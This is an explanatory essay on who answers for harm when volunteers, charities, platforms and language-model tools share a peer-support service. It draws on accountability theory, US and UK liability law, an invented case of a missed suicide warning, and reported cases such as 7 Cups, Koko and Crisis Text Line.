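# Who answers for harm when an AI system is one of several supporters in a peer-support network

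## Peer support and what it means to answer for harm

Peer support is help with distress, illness or recovery from people who have been through something similar. It is not clinical treatment, and supporters do not diagnose or prescribe. They rely on their own experience rather than clinical credentials, though many services give them some training. Supporters may be volunteers, paid workers, or friends and relatives of the person they help.

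Mutual-aid groups are probably the best-known form of peer support, largely because of Alcoholics Anonymous, which began in the United States in 1935. Members meet, take turns talking about their own trouble, and listen to one another. Such a group often has no staff and, strictly, no clients, since the person who listens this week may need the listening next week. On volunteer phone and text lines, a charity recruits, trains and schedules the volunteers, and connects whoever rings or writes to whoever is free. The two are usually strangers, and a long conversation may outlast one volunteer's shift. Many of these lines are not peer support in the strict sense, because they do not ask whether their volunteers have been ill themselves. American "warmlines", which people ring before things reach a crisis, generally do ask.

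Online communities have the loosest arrangement. Someone posts in a forum or chat group, hundreds may read the post, and each reader can choose whether to answer. Volunteer moderators remove abuse and sometimes step in when a post sounds dangerous, but the company that owns the site decides what the moderators can see.

Peer specialists, by contrast, are paid for this work. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the job at Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, whose staff and leaders have themselves recovered from troubles like those of the people they serve. A specialist there listens, asks what matters most right now, looks for housing, food or benefits that the person can get, helps with the forms without taking them over, and checks later whether any of it worked. One specialist described the job as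 "all about mutuality", with the specialist and the person being helped sharing their experiences as equals. Peer specialists often lack the formal training and institutional standing of clinicians, and many peer-run organisations still work largely on paper, which matters when someone later asks what happened.

In all but the smallest groups, several parties each control part of the help. A service organisation (a charity, a company or a peer-run body) recruits the supporters and offers the service. A platform, which may belong to the service organisation, hosts the conversations. Where a language model drafts or sorts messages, the model company that develops it is also involved, though it usually has little direct contact with the others.

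### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a charity runs a night chat for people in distress, staffed by volunteers who have been through depression themselves. It rents the chat software from a platform, which has built in one tool that summarises a user's messages and another that drafts replies. Both tools run on a language model that the platform buys from a model company. Because the charity chose to switch the tools on, it is the deployer, the party that puts an AI system to use in a service, although the platform could arguably be called the deployer too.

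One night a woman writes eleven messages in twenty minutes, mostly about her job and not sleeping. In the eighth she mentions that she has said goodbye to her sister. The model's summary covers the job and the sleep but leaves out the goodbye. Daniel, a volunteer, reads the summary, softens the model's draft reply in two places and sends it. Then his shift ends and the chat passes to Joan, another volunteer. Joan scrolls back through the messages, sees the line about the sister, and wrongly assumes that Daniel has already raised the alarm. The charity has a moderator on duty who can call the emergency services, but the moderator is watching forty chats on a screen that the platform provides, and it shows no warning. Before morning the woman suffers a serious injury.

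Daniel, Joan, the charity the moderator works for, the platform and the model company all had some part in this. The facts do not show whether the summary was poor by the standard of such tools, what the charity had taught its volunteers about checking summaries, or why the screen stayed blank.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and audit

People who ask "who answers for this?" may want an explanation, an admission of fault, money, or an inspection of the records. They get one without the others more often than everyday speech suggests.

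Accountability is the most loosely used term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, though none need follow. A company does not become accountable just by choosing to publish a statement, because it was free to say nothing. Open records are not enough either, because they do not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise them. Control through orders and incentives given beforehand is also different from accountability, which requires reasons for past conduct. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions" so that the definition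 would include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress.

In the night chat, Daniel is accountable to the charity if its managers can call him in, ask why he did not read the messages himself, and take him off the rota. The model company's accountability to the injured woman is a separate matter that depends on whether she, or someone acting for her, can make it explain anything. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw four questions from Bovens's definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The woman's family, a regulator, a journalist and the charity's trustees are all possible forums, and they would ask different things.

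A forum can also hold the wrong actor responsible. Peng and colleagues showed 16 peer specialists and 10 service users comic strips about a model that recommends services. The specialists feared that users would blame them for the model's mistakes, since they would be the ones passing on its advice. This was a prediction, as ten of the specialists seldom used such models in their work and none of the service users had used one during peer support. Still, it describes Daniel's position well enough, because his name is on the reply.

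Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, even if no court or other body ever judges them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share, none of which refers to the law: the person's conduct must have a causal connection with the outcome, the person must have been able to know what might follow, and the person must have been free to act otherwise. The entry retells a case from Donald Gotterbarn, a writer on computing ethics, about a programmer asked to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to a set height. The programmer did exactly that and never considered that someone might be underneath. A technician later sent the device down to table height, and it crushed a patient. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to consider this possibility, even if the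 law did not require it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. A delivery firm that chose, trained and supervised its driver with care will still commonly have to pay if the driver carelessly knocks someone down while making deliveries. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Cooper and colleagues note that a party may be a target because it has money or a senior place in a hierarchy, even if it isn't directly responsible for the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, warned against treating liability as enough, because once someone has been found to pay, the others can consider themselves free of responsibility. Accountability in her sense extends to everyone connected with the outcome.

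A person can also be accountable without being at fault or in debt to anyone. When a parliament forces out a minister over a blunder deep in the department, the minister has had to explain it, face judgement and suffer for it, but may have done nothing wrong and owes nobody damages.

An audit is a systematic check, by someone with access to the records, of how a service or system behaved. It may give a forum everything it needs without holding anyone to account. Bovens points to public audit offices, which expose waste and recommend changes but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament. The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 was similar to an audit. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) recounts that the commission interviewed hundreds of people, read thousands of documents, some of them top secret, and published 567 pages, but had decided that its aim was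 not "to assign individual blame". One of its chairmen said later that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the restraint was understandable but had a drawback, because a full account of a failure seems to be a reason to look for individual responsibility, not to leave it out.

The list of parties leaves out the model, as Cooper and colleagues would. They repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but intends nothing. The encyclopedia also describes the opposing view of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an artificial agent can be morally accountable if, at a suitable level of description, it behaves as an agent does. People can then deal with it directly, they argue, by modifying or deleting it. Their critics reply that this draws attention away from the people who built and deployed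 the system. Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, deleting the summariser would not compensate the woman or explain to her family why the charity had relied on it.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected the common solutions of holding the person at the top responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible together, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each individual by what they caused and what they could have avoided.

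Thompson's later work explains how to apply those tests, and the night chat is a difficult case for them. Under the ordinary causal test, we ask whether the outcome would have happened but for this person's act or omission. Suppose an ambulance called at any point before dawn would have arrived in time. Then nearly everyone involved meets the test. If the summary had kept the line about the sister, Daniel would probably have acted; if Joan had asked him, she would have learned that he had not; if the screen had lit up, the moderator would have called. Each failure was necessary to the harm, so the test gives no way to choose among them. Thompson accepts this limit. Being one causal factor among several does not make anybody *the* cause, and to single someone out we need a further judgement about what we were entitled to expect of that person.

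He is less patient with the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because the same reasoning would excuse everyone. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For the charity, the question is whether it should have expected warnings to go missing at a hand-off (the point where a user or a task passes from one supporter to another), even if it could not have predicted Joan's assumption about Daniel.

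Bovens looks at the same problem from the forum's side and describes four ways to assign responsibility. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor. It can call the person at the top to account and leave that person to deal with subordinates internally. It can pick any member to answer for all, which is quick but usually unjust. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which is fairest but needs the most information. Bovens was writing about public bodies, but a peer-support network is often not a single body. Its parties may be linked only by contracts and terms of service, so there may be no one at the top to call to account.

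The network may not even be a group in the sense some philosophers require. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* considers a random collection of people who could have acted together but did not. Each may be responsible for failing to contribute, but nothing connects them in a way that would make the collection itself responsible as well. This describes the hundreds of strangers who read a frightening post and scroll on better than it describes the charity, which has a rota, a purpose and a bank account.

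Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) applied the problem of many hands to computing. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the habit of treating software faults as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. In her view, software involves many hands at several levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions, different teams write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in the interface between hardware and code. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, added in 2022 that developers now build on models that other companies have already trained, so one component of a system may itself be the work of many hands. The night chat's summariser is one such component, made for general use and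 applied to a particular task by people who did not make it.

Writers use "the problem of many hands" to mean different things. Some mean that it is hard to find out who did what. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define it more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. The term covers three different situations, and the night chat could be any of them.

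Nobody may have done wrong. Suppose the summariser is as good as any available, and even the best sometimes omit a line. In its handbook, the charity tells volunteers to work from the summaries, so that fewer people wait, and to report any danger before they hand over a chat. Daniel saw no danger and reported none. Joan knew the rule and reasonably assumed he had reported what she could see. The harm came from the combination of two sensible instructions. Floridi has argued that individually morally neutral acts can together cause harm, and that in such cases we should start from the person harmed and ask who can change their conduct, regardless of intentions. Thompson would first look harder for fault in whoever had the knowledge and power to redesign the procedure and did not. But he concedes that procedures, too, are often the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left.

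In other cases, somebody did wrong but nobody can show who. The line about the sister may have vanished because the model dropped it, or because the platform's software shortened the conversation before passing it on. If one of the two companies made a careless error and the platform keeps no copy of what it sent, that company is morally culpable in the full sense, but no forum can identify it. Better records would supply the missing evidence. Cooper and colleagues, writing about harms that pass through ready-made models, regard tracing them as a technical challenge that people can meet, not a limit on what anyone could know.

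The remaining possibility is that everyone did a little wrong. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, testing was inadequate, the makers had exaggerated the machine's reliability, and accident reports were poorly followed up. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she ignored them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each person's failing might not have been fatal without the others.

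More evidence would not settle a case like that, because even when everyone's part is known, the parts may seem too small for the result. Thompson thinks that even after a forum has blamed each person as far as it fairly can, the total blame may fall short of the harm. Daniel skimmed, Joan did not ask, the charity gave one moderator forty chats, and the two companies sold a summariser without checking how often it dropped a single line, but on most nights none of this would have hurt anyone.

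## How accountability is spread among volunteers, organisations and platforms

The parties to a peer-support conversation know different things about it and have different things to lose, whether or not a language model takes part. A volunteer can read all of one chat and none of the next, while a platform may store every chat without anyone there reading them. The table below describes a typical service with no AI, though the details vary considerably with contracts and local law.

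| Party | Controls | Can see | Answers to | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Their own words, and whether to raise an alarm | The conversation in front of them | The service organisation | A place on the rota; rarely, money |
| Paid peer specialist | The same, plus practical help with forms and referrals | One person's situation over weeks or months | An employer, a supervisor and a certifying body | Job and certificate |
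| Service organisation | Recruitment, training, shifts, emergency rules | What supporters report and the software shows | Trustees or owners, funders, courts | Money, contracts, reputation |
| Platform | Sign-up, alerts, storage, the design of the chat | Potentially every message | Customers, owners and, in some countries, a regulator | Contracts, fines, access to a market |
| Moderators of an independent forum | Who may join and which posts stay up | Posts, and complaints from members | Members and one another | The forum; in principle, their own savings |

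### Volunteers

Unpaid supporters in the United States rarely have to pay for honest mistakes. The United States Code's *Volunteer Protection* (2020) chapter contains the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which Congress passed because it believed fear of lawsuits was driving volunteers away. The Act protects people who volunteer for a nonprofit organisation or government body from liability for harm they cause in that work, but only if they were acting within their responsibilities and held any licence or certificate that was "appropriate or required". It does not cover harm caused by wilful or criminal misconduct, recklessness, gross negligence or "conscious, flagrant indifference" to the other person's safety, or harm caused by driving a vehicle for which the state requires a licence or insurance.

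Under these conditions, volunteers are still protected from liability for ordinary carelessness, such as reading too fast or forgetting to pass something on, which causes most of what goes wrong in a chat. A volunteer who reads an explicit plan for suicide and logs off without telling anyone is more likely to be held liable, because a court might call that gross negligence. Volunteers also lose the protection if they were convicted of a violent crime or a sexual offence for the misconduct, if the misconduct was a hate crime or broke civil rights law, or if they were drunk or on drugs at the time.

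The Act defines a volunteer as someone who receives no more than $500 a year beyond expenses, and it does not cover people who give their time to a commercial company. A volunteer who loses the protection through gross negligence still pays only their share of the damages for pain, distress and other non-financial losses, as long as they were acting within their responsibilities and none of the exclusions for crimes, civil rights violations or intoxication applies. If the court finds them 10 per cent responsible, they pay a tenth of those damages. Under joint and several liability, the injured person could demand the full sum from any one of the liable parties. The charity remains as liable as it was before, and may still sue its own volunteer. States may add conditions requiring the organisation to train its volunteers, to answer for them as an employer would, or to carry insurance or some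 equivalent. Without a requirement for insurance or an equivalent, an injured person may have a good claim against a charity that has no money.

England has no such immunity. A volunteer there who takes on the care of someone in distress can owe them a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Under the Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015, judges must consider whether the defendant was acting for the benefit of society and had taken a generally responsible approach to other people's safety, but they may still find the volunteer negligent. The practical difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a claimant in either country would usually prefer to pursue the charity and its insurer.

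### Organisations

The claimant can reach the charity by two routes. One is vicarious liability, the rule that makes a delivery firm pay for harm caused by its careless driver. It applies only if the supporter committed a wrong, so the charity is not vicariously liable for a volunteer who behaved reasonably. American courts generally look at how far the organisation had the right to control the work, and the absence of wages is not decisive. English courts ask whether the relationship was employment or akin to it, and then whether the wrong was closely connected with the person's tasks. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court accepted that the unpaid role of an elder in a Jehovah's Witness congregation was akin to employment, but held that the congregation was not liable for a rape he had committed, because the crime was not closely enough connected with his work as an elder. A helpline volunteer's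 misreading of a message while on shift would meet that test much more easily, because the charity recruited the volunteer to answer messages.

Some American states protect the charity as well. New Jersey, where the peer specialists in Peng and colleagues' study work, still protects many charities from negligence claims by the people they serve.

The other route concerns the organisation's own promises. In general, neither American nor English law obliges a stranger to rescue anybody, so people who scroll past a frightening post have broken no legal duty. But American courts often follow a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, anyone who takes on a service, paid or not, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical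 harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the other person was harmed because they relied on them. A charity that advertises a night chat with a moderator who can send an ambulance is inviting people to rely on it, and someone who writes in may put off ringing a relative or a crisis line.

A charity's legal duty to the people it offers to listen to is less clear. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because it feared that such a duty would discourage people from offering or seeking this kind of help. Other courts could decide differently, especially where a service has promised more than listening. Awkwardly, this means an organisation can reduce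 its legal exposure by promising less.

### Certification and supervision

Paid peer specialists also answer to certifiers, outside any lawsuit. The *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification*, published in 2023 by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) and updated in 2026, offer a template for the certifications that 49 of the 50 states run or endorse. They recommend 40 to 60 hours of training on subjects that include ethics, crisis response and suicide prevention, but actual requirements range from under 25 hours to 480. Where a state also requires supervised work before certification, SAMHSA recommends a maximum of 120 hours, though some states require 2,000.

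The ethics standard matters most for accountability. Under it, anyone should be able to anonymously report a breach by a peer worker or the organisation that hired them. An impartial committee of certified peer workers, independent of the certifying body, should review the report and act on it. This committee comes close to what Bovens meant by a forum, though unlike in most forums, its members would have done the job themselves. But the standards are guidance, and a state may ignore them.

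SAMHSA counted 36 state certifications that don't require criminal background checks and leave them to employers. It worries that checks shut out capable people, many of whom have a criminal record for reasons connected with the illness or addiction that qualifies them for the work. That concern seems fair, but without a required check, users can learn little about a specialist's past from a certificate and have to trust that the employer looked.

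Funders also oversee peer support. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays for it under conditions that its federal agency, CMS (2007), set out in a letter to state directors. The service must fit into the person's plan of care, and the specialist must have any training and credential the state requires. Supervision "must be provided by a competent mental health professional", as each state defines one (quoted in NAMI, 2025). NAMI, a mental health charity, has asked CMS to make clear that senior peer specialists qualify. SAMHSA goes further and wants certified supervisors to have worked as peers.

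Because of this disagreement, a specialist may have to explain to a clinician why nobody carried out a risk assessment, or to a former peer worker why the conversation turned into one. None of these arrangements apply to a charity's unpaid volunteers unless the charity adopts them.

### How supporters decide in practice

In *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, Sim and Choo (2026) interviewed 20 supporters in Singapore about how they handle these decisions. The supporters were aged 18 to 54 and had between six months and more than ten years of experience, online, in person or both. All had received training through their organisations, typically in peer support or psychological first aid. The interviews averaged about 38 minutes and covered how the supporters came to the work, what they found hard, where they drew boundaries and what they thought of digital and AI tools. Three researchers coded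 the transcripts independently and resolved their differences through discussion.

Supporters often relied on personal judgement rather than a formal protocol to decide when to escalate a case to someone with more authority or skill, and how to balance confidentiality against safety. Some organisations had escalation rules, guides to phrasing and regular supervision, and one used colour-coded check-ins that let supporters step back without embarrassment. Elsewhere, a supporter recalled little beyond reminders to "do your self-care". Supporters without much backing made up their own rules, often after burning out. One told those she was helping that she could not be there for them because she was going through something herself.

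The supporters applied the same concern to AI. They cared less about whether a model could sound warm than about who would carry the risk if they used it. Several would accept editable drafts, suggested phrasing or summaries to help with continuity, as long as a person made the decision. One proposed a scale of distress from one to ten and thought AI might help between one and three, but that from three upwards people would see the letters without reading them. Her two ranges overlap at three. Sim and Choo conclude that a model could shape a conversation while the supporter remained responsible for catching its mistakes.

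The study relied on twenty people's recollections and did not check them against case records, so it cannot establish how often escalation goes wrong. Every participant had been trained by an organisation, so it may well understate how alone an untrained supporter is. Its account of uneven backing does resemble the findings of *Mental Health Services Act (MHSA) Innovation Technology Suite Evaluation* (Sorkin, Mukamel and colleagues, 2020) on a Californian project, where counties differed greatly in how they hired, trained and supervised their peer workers.

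### Platforms

Under American law, someone harmed by advice posted on a website usually has to bring any claim against the person who wrote it, not the site's owner. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else supplied. The protection generally holds even if the platform knew about the post and left it up. It doesn't cover the platform's own words, and it has exceptions, including federal criminal law. Whether it covers text written by a language model is disputed.

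*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) shows how far Section 230 can protect a platform. Experience Project was a site where people anonymously discussed shared experiences in groups. A man used it to find another user who sold him heroin, and he died because the drug contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site was more than a passive host because its software recommended groups and emailed users about new posts. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the owner anyway, because these features only helped users to communicate with one another.

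A platform that promises to act may be more exposed to liability. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. A Yahoo employee told her the company would remove them, but it did nothing for about two months. The same appeals court rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had undertaken, because removing posts is what publishers do. But it let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she had relied on. So a charity that undertakes to help can take on a legal duty by doing so, but Section 230 may override that kind of duty when the help consists of moderating other people's posts.

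Section 230 is less obviously useful to an organisation when its own volunteers speak on its behalf, because a court may well decide that their words are the organisation's own.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 instead imposes duties that a regulator, Ofcom, enforces. A service where users can encounter one another's content must assess the risk that some of it will be illegal, take proportionate steps to prevent the worst of it, remove illegal material swiftly once it learns of it, and give people an easy way to report posts and complain. The relevant offence is intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide. After its *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000 in May 2026 for breaching most of these duties. The forum had blocked British internet addresses in July 2025, but registered British users could still get in. Antoniou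 (2026), in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*, notes that people had cited the forum in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have the service blocked.

That forum was not a peer-support service, but a well-intentioned forum has the same duties. Much of what goes wrong in peer support still falls outside them. Clumsy advice is rarely a crime, and a warning that nobody acts on is not illegal content. A charity's own helpline chat may not be covered at all, because the Act does not count people who work for the provider, including volunteers, as users. Penalties go to the state, and the Act gives an injured person no general right to damages.

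### Groups with no legal body behind them

Many peer forums are run by a few of their members, who approve posts and ban troublemakers. One of them pays for the hosting or opened the group on a large social network. There is no organisation running the forum that could be sued, insure the moderators or be vicariously liable for them.

In the United States, Section 230 is the main legal protection for such a group. It covers users as well as providers, so it generally protects moderators from liability for posts that others write. The Volunteer Protection Act may also help. Its definition of a nonprofit organisation includes any not-for-profit body that operates mainly for charitable, health or similar purposes, and does not require incorporation. Whether an informal group of four friends counts as an organisation is open to argument.

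If no company or other body controls who can use a forum, the UK's Online Safety Act treats the individuals who control access as its provider, so a volunteer who runs the group can be legally responsible for assessing risks and handling complaints. English law does not generally treat an unincorporated group as a legal person, so claims over its conduct tend to be made against individual members.

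### A failure in California

The company 7 Cups runs a website and app on which volunteer "listeners" offer emotional support to strangers. Mashable reported that it also depends on volunteers to moderate chat rooms and lead group sessions. One listener told the Investigative Journalism Bureau, a Canadian reporting centre, that she took a ten-minute multiple-choice quiz and was immediately helping someone in a violent relationship. Because 7 Cups is a company, its listeners seem to fall outside the Volunteer Protection Act.

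In 2018 a group of Californian counties chose 7 Cups for a mental health technology programme, partly for clients with serious mental illness. Mashable's *California paid 7 Cups millions for a mental health app* (2024) describes what followed. By April 2019 county staff and contractors testing the service had received unwanted sexual messages, and one had encountered a user who described a hypothetical act of child abuse in graphic detail. Kern County stopped using the app, citing unmoderated chat rooms and the difficulty of keeping dangerous people from becoming listeners. In August CalMHSA, the state-wide agency that managed the contract, gave notice to end it. By then 7 Cups had received an estimated $6.7 million.

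Few of the people who asked why the contract ended got an explanation. 7 Cups disputed the termination, and under the settlement it paid the agency $460,382, the agency paid it $309,277, and both agreed to keep the settlement's existence secret. The public evaluation by Sorkin and colleagues recorded that the agency had ended the contract "for convenience". When a member of the state's mental health oversight commission said in February 2020 that 7 Cups had disappeared from the presentations without explanation, an agency official replied that the counties had found the product did not fit their needs. The advocacy group Cal Voices requested the records and received many, but not the settlement, which Mashable later obtained. The company's chief executive, Glen Moriarty, told Mashable that nobody had told him what the testers found.

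Mashable's reporting has limits. Anonymous sources said that safety was critical to the decision, but they also mentioned slow delivery of features. The messages reached testers, and Mashable does not identify a county client who came to harm. The company did lose the contract, but the public did not learn why, so other buyers and users of such services had nothing to judge. Rebecca Ruiz, who reported the story, told Blum (2024), in *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers*, that platforms have an incentive to verify people less, because every check slows the growth that attracts employers and insurers. She saw few ways of holding them accountable apart from journalism.

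### The night chat without the model

Suppose the charity in the invented case had never switched on the AI tools. Daniel reads the messages himself, misses the line about the sister and writes his own reply. The rest of the night goes as before. Joan assumes he has raised the alarm, and no warning appears on the moderator's screen.

Daniel's position is now simpler and rather worse, because the words were in front of him and he can't say that a summary left them out. In the United States he would still probably owe no damages, as an unpaid volunteer for a nonprofit who made an ordinary mistake on shift. Joan is at greater risk of liability because she noticed the danger, but her wrong assumption about a colleague falls short of flagrant indifference. An English court could find either of them negligent, though it would first consider that they were giving up their night to help a stranger.

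The charity is the obvious defendant in both countries. It may be vicariously liable for the two volunteers and for the moderator, whom the Volunteer Protection Act does not protect if the charity pays a wage. The woman's lawyers might do better to base the claim on the charity's own arrangements than on the conduct of these three people. Its service included emergency help, so they would argue that the charity had undertaken to provide that help with reasonable care, and that it failed to do so by having one moderator for forty chats and no rule for confirming an alarm at a hand-off. The charity would cite *Nally* and reply that it had offered company and had not undertaken to rescue anyone. In a state like New Jersey, it might be immune from the claim.

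The platform would probably escape liability for anything Daniel or Joan wrote. Its liability for the blank screen is less clear. Section 230 may well block a claim that the platform failed to monitor messages. A court might let a claim proceed if it alleged that the platform sold alert software that did not work, though the woman would still have to show that the platform owed a duty to her as well as to the charity. Whatever a court decides, the charity has a contract and can demand an explanation. The woman has no contract with the platform beyond, perhaps, some terms of use, and she may never learn why the screen stayed blank if the charity and the platform settle privately, as 7 Cups and CalMHSA did.

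## Where a language model enters a support network, and what happened when it did

When the tools are switched on in the night chat, the model drafts replies for Daniel, the volunteer. The woman never writes to the model directly, and she sees its draft only after Daniel has read it. In real support networks, language models have been used in other places, such as a members' group, a closed helpline's website, or a private conversation that the person's friends and therapist don't know about. Where the model is placed largely determines who can read its output before somebody relies on it, and who can turn it off.

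Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from journalists, and several of the cases involve no known injury. Still, the cases show who chose the model and who had to explain it once people complained.

### Drafting replies for supporters

Koko is a peer-support service whose users ask one another for help, partly through the chat platform Discord. In October 2022 it began offering helpers draft replies from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, helpers could edit a draft, send it unchanged or reject it. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris said that about 4,000 people had received support this way, in some 30,000 messages. He reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko still ended the test after a few days because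 Morris thought the messages "felt kind of sterile".

Morris described the test on Twitter a few months later, and most of the backlash was about one line: "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had tricked people in distress. Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" were himself and his team. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he added that recipients had seen the words "written in collaboration with kokobot". But Koko promised to connect its users with "real people who truly get you", so anyone who overlooked the label had good reason to think a person had written the whole message.

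The linguist Emily Bender asked Vice whether Koko was "foisting all of the accountability onto the community members" who chose to use the drafts. Koko had chosen the model and built the tool, and only Koko could end the test. But only the helper read a draft before it went out, and the helper was another user who might well be waiting for help too. Morris noticed that some messages seemed "largely unedited by the help provider". The faster replies fit that observation, though they may only show that helpers had less to type.

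No ethics board reviewed the test. Morris argued that a university would have classed it as exempt from the usual consent rules, but other researchers told Vice that an experiment on people seeking mental health support needed both review and informed consent. Morris answered reporters' questions, and Koko had already dropped the feature. Nobody with authority over Koko required him to explain anything, so this was only a weak form of accountability.

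*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test with users of another peer-support platform, TalkLife. Between April and September 2021, the study recruited 300 users and randomly assigned 139 to write with AI suggestions and 161 to write without them. Everyone received a short training in empathy and then answered ten existing TalkLife posts. Those in the AI group could click a prompt to get suggested sentences to insert or to replace their own. For example, the system might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

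Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted reply 47 per cent of the time and the unassisted one 37 per cent, and otherwise rated them equal. A separate program scored the empathy expressed in each reply from 0 to 6. The AI group averaged 1.77 and the other group 1.48, a difference of almost 20 per cent, although both scores are low. Among supporters who said they found writing replies hard, the difference was 39 per cent, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact.

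The unassisted group also did better than the people who had originally answered the same posts on TalkLife, whose replies averaged 1.11. That difference is larger than the one between the trial's two groups. The training may explain the difference, or the study may have attracted users who already cared more about supporting others. Either way, a charity that wants warmer replies could reasonably try training its volunteers before it buys software.

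The trial's safeguards also limit what we can learn from it about accountability. Sharma and colleagues ran it outside the live platform and filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, and nobody in distress was waiting for the replies. Participants could report unsafe material, and they reported about 3 per cent of the suggestions, most of which were irrelevant rather than unsafe. Among posts and suggestions together, the researchers found six cases that deserved more attention, including a post about self-harm that the filter had missed because of its unusual spelling. On a live service, a supporter might have been the only person to notice that post.

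Models have improved so much since 2022 that the technology in both tests is out of date, and we can infer little from the empathy scores about what a current model would write. But the night chat divides the work much as Koko did, with a company supplying the words and a volunteer putting their name to them.

### Volunteers who use a model unasked

A language model can also enter a service without anyone in charge choosing it. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) draws on interviews with volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people in crisis by text message. Some had started using ChatGPT on their own initiative to correct their writing, look up mental health topics, or search for ways to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One volunteer described asking it for advice, choosing one or two points, adding an idea of their own and sending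 the result. Another copied parts of real conversations into ChatGPT and asked how to reply.

Crisis Text Line already gives its volunteers a menu of resources that qualified experts have checked. It uses AI for training and for deciding who needs help most urgently, but says that human counsellors handle all conversations. In a sense this is still true when a volunteer uses a chatbot's advice, since the volunteer decides what to send. But the person texting can't tell that some of the advice came from a chatbot, and a supervisor reviewing the conversation would presumably see only the volunteer's final message. The volunteer may be the only person in the network who knows that a model was involved, and has little reason to mention it if something goes wrong.

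Pasting in a conversation also passes it to a company the texter never chose. In 2022, reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit spin-off developing customer service software. The charity ended the arrangement after protests. It could do so because it had made the decision itself and knew where the data went. When a volunteer opens ChatGPT in another window, the charity hasn't made that decision and doesn't know where the data goes.

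Neville does not count how many volunteers do this or describe any resulting injury, but a few interviews are enough to establish that it happens. The temptation is easy to understand, and several of the supporters Sim and Choo interviewed were open to suggested phrasing. Trans Lifeline, another American service, promises that machine learning does not shape its support, but it can keep that promise only if every volunteer follows it.

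### A chatbot in place of a helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close the helpline it had run for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to the public radio station WAER (2023). On 31 March the chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the helpline's volunteers by email that NEDA would begin moving to a "fully automated resource" called Tessa.

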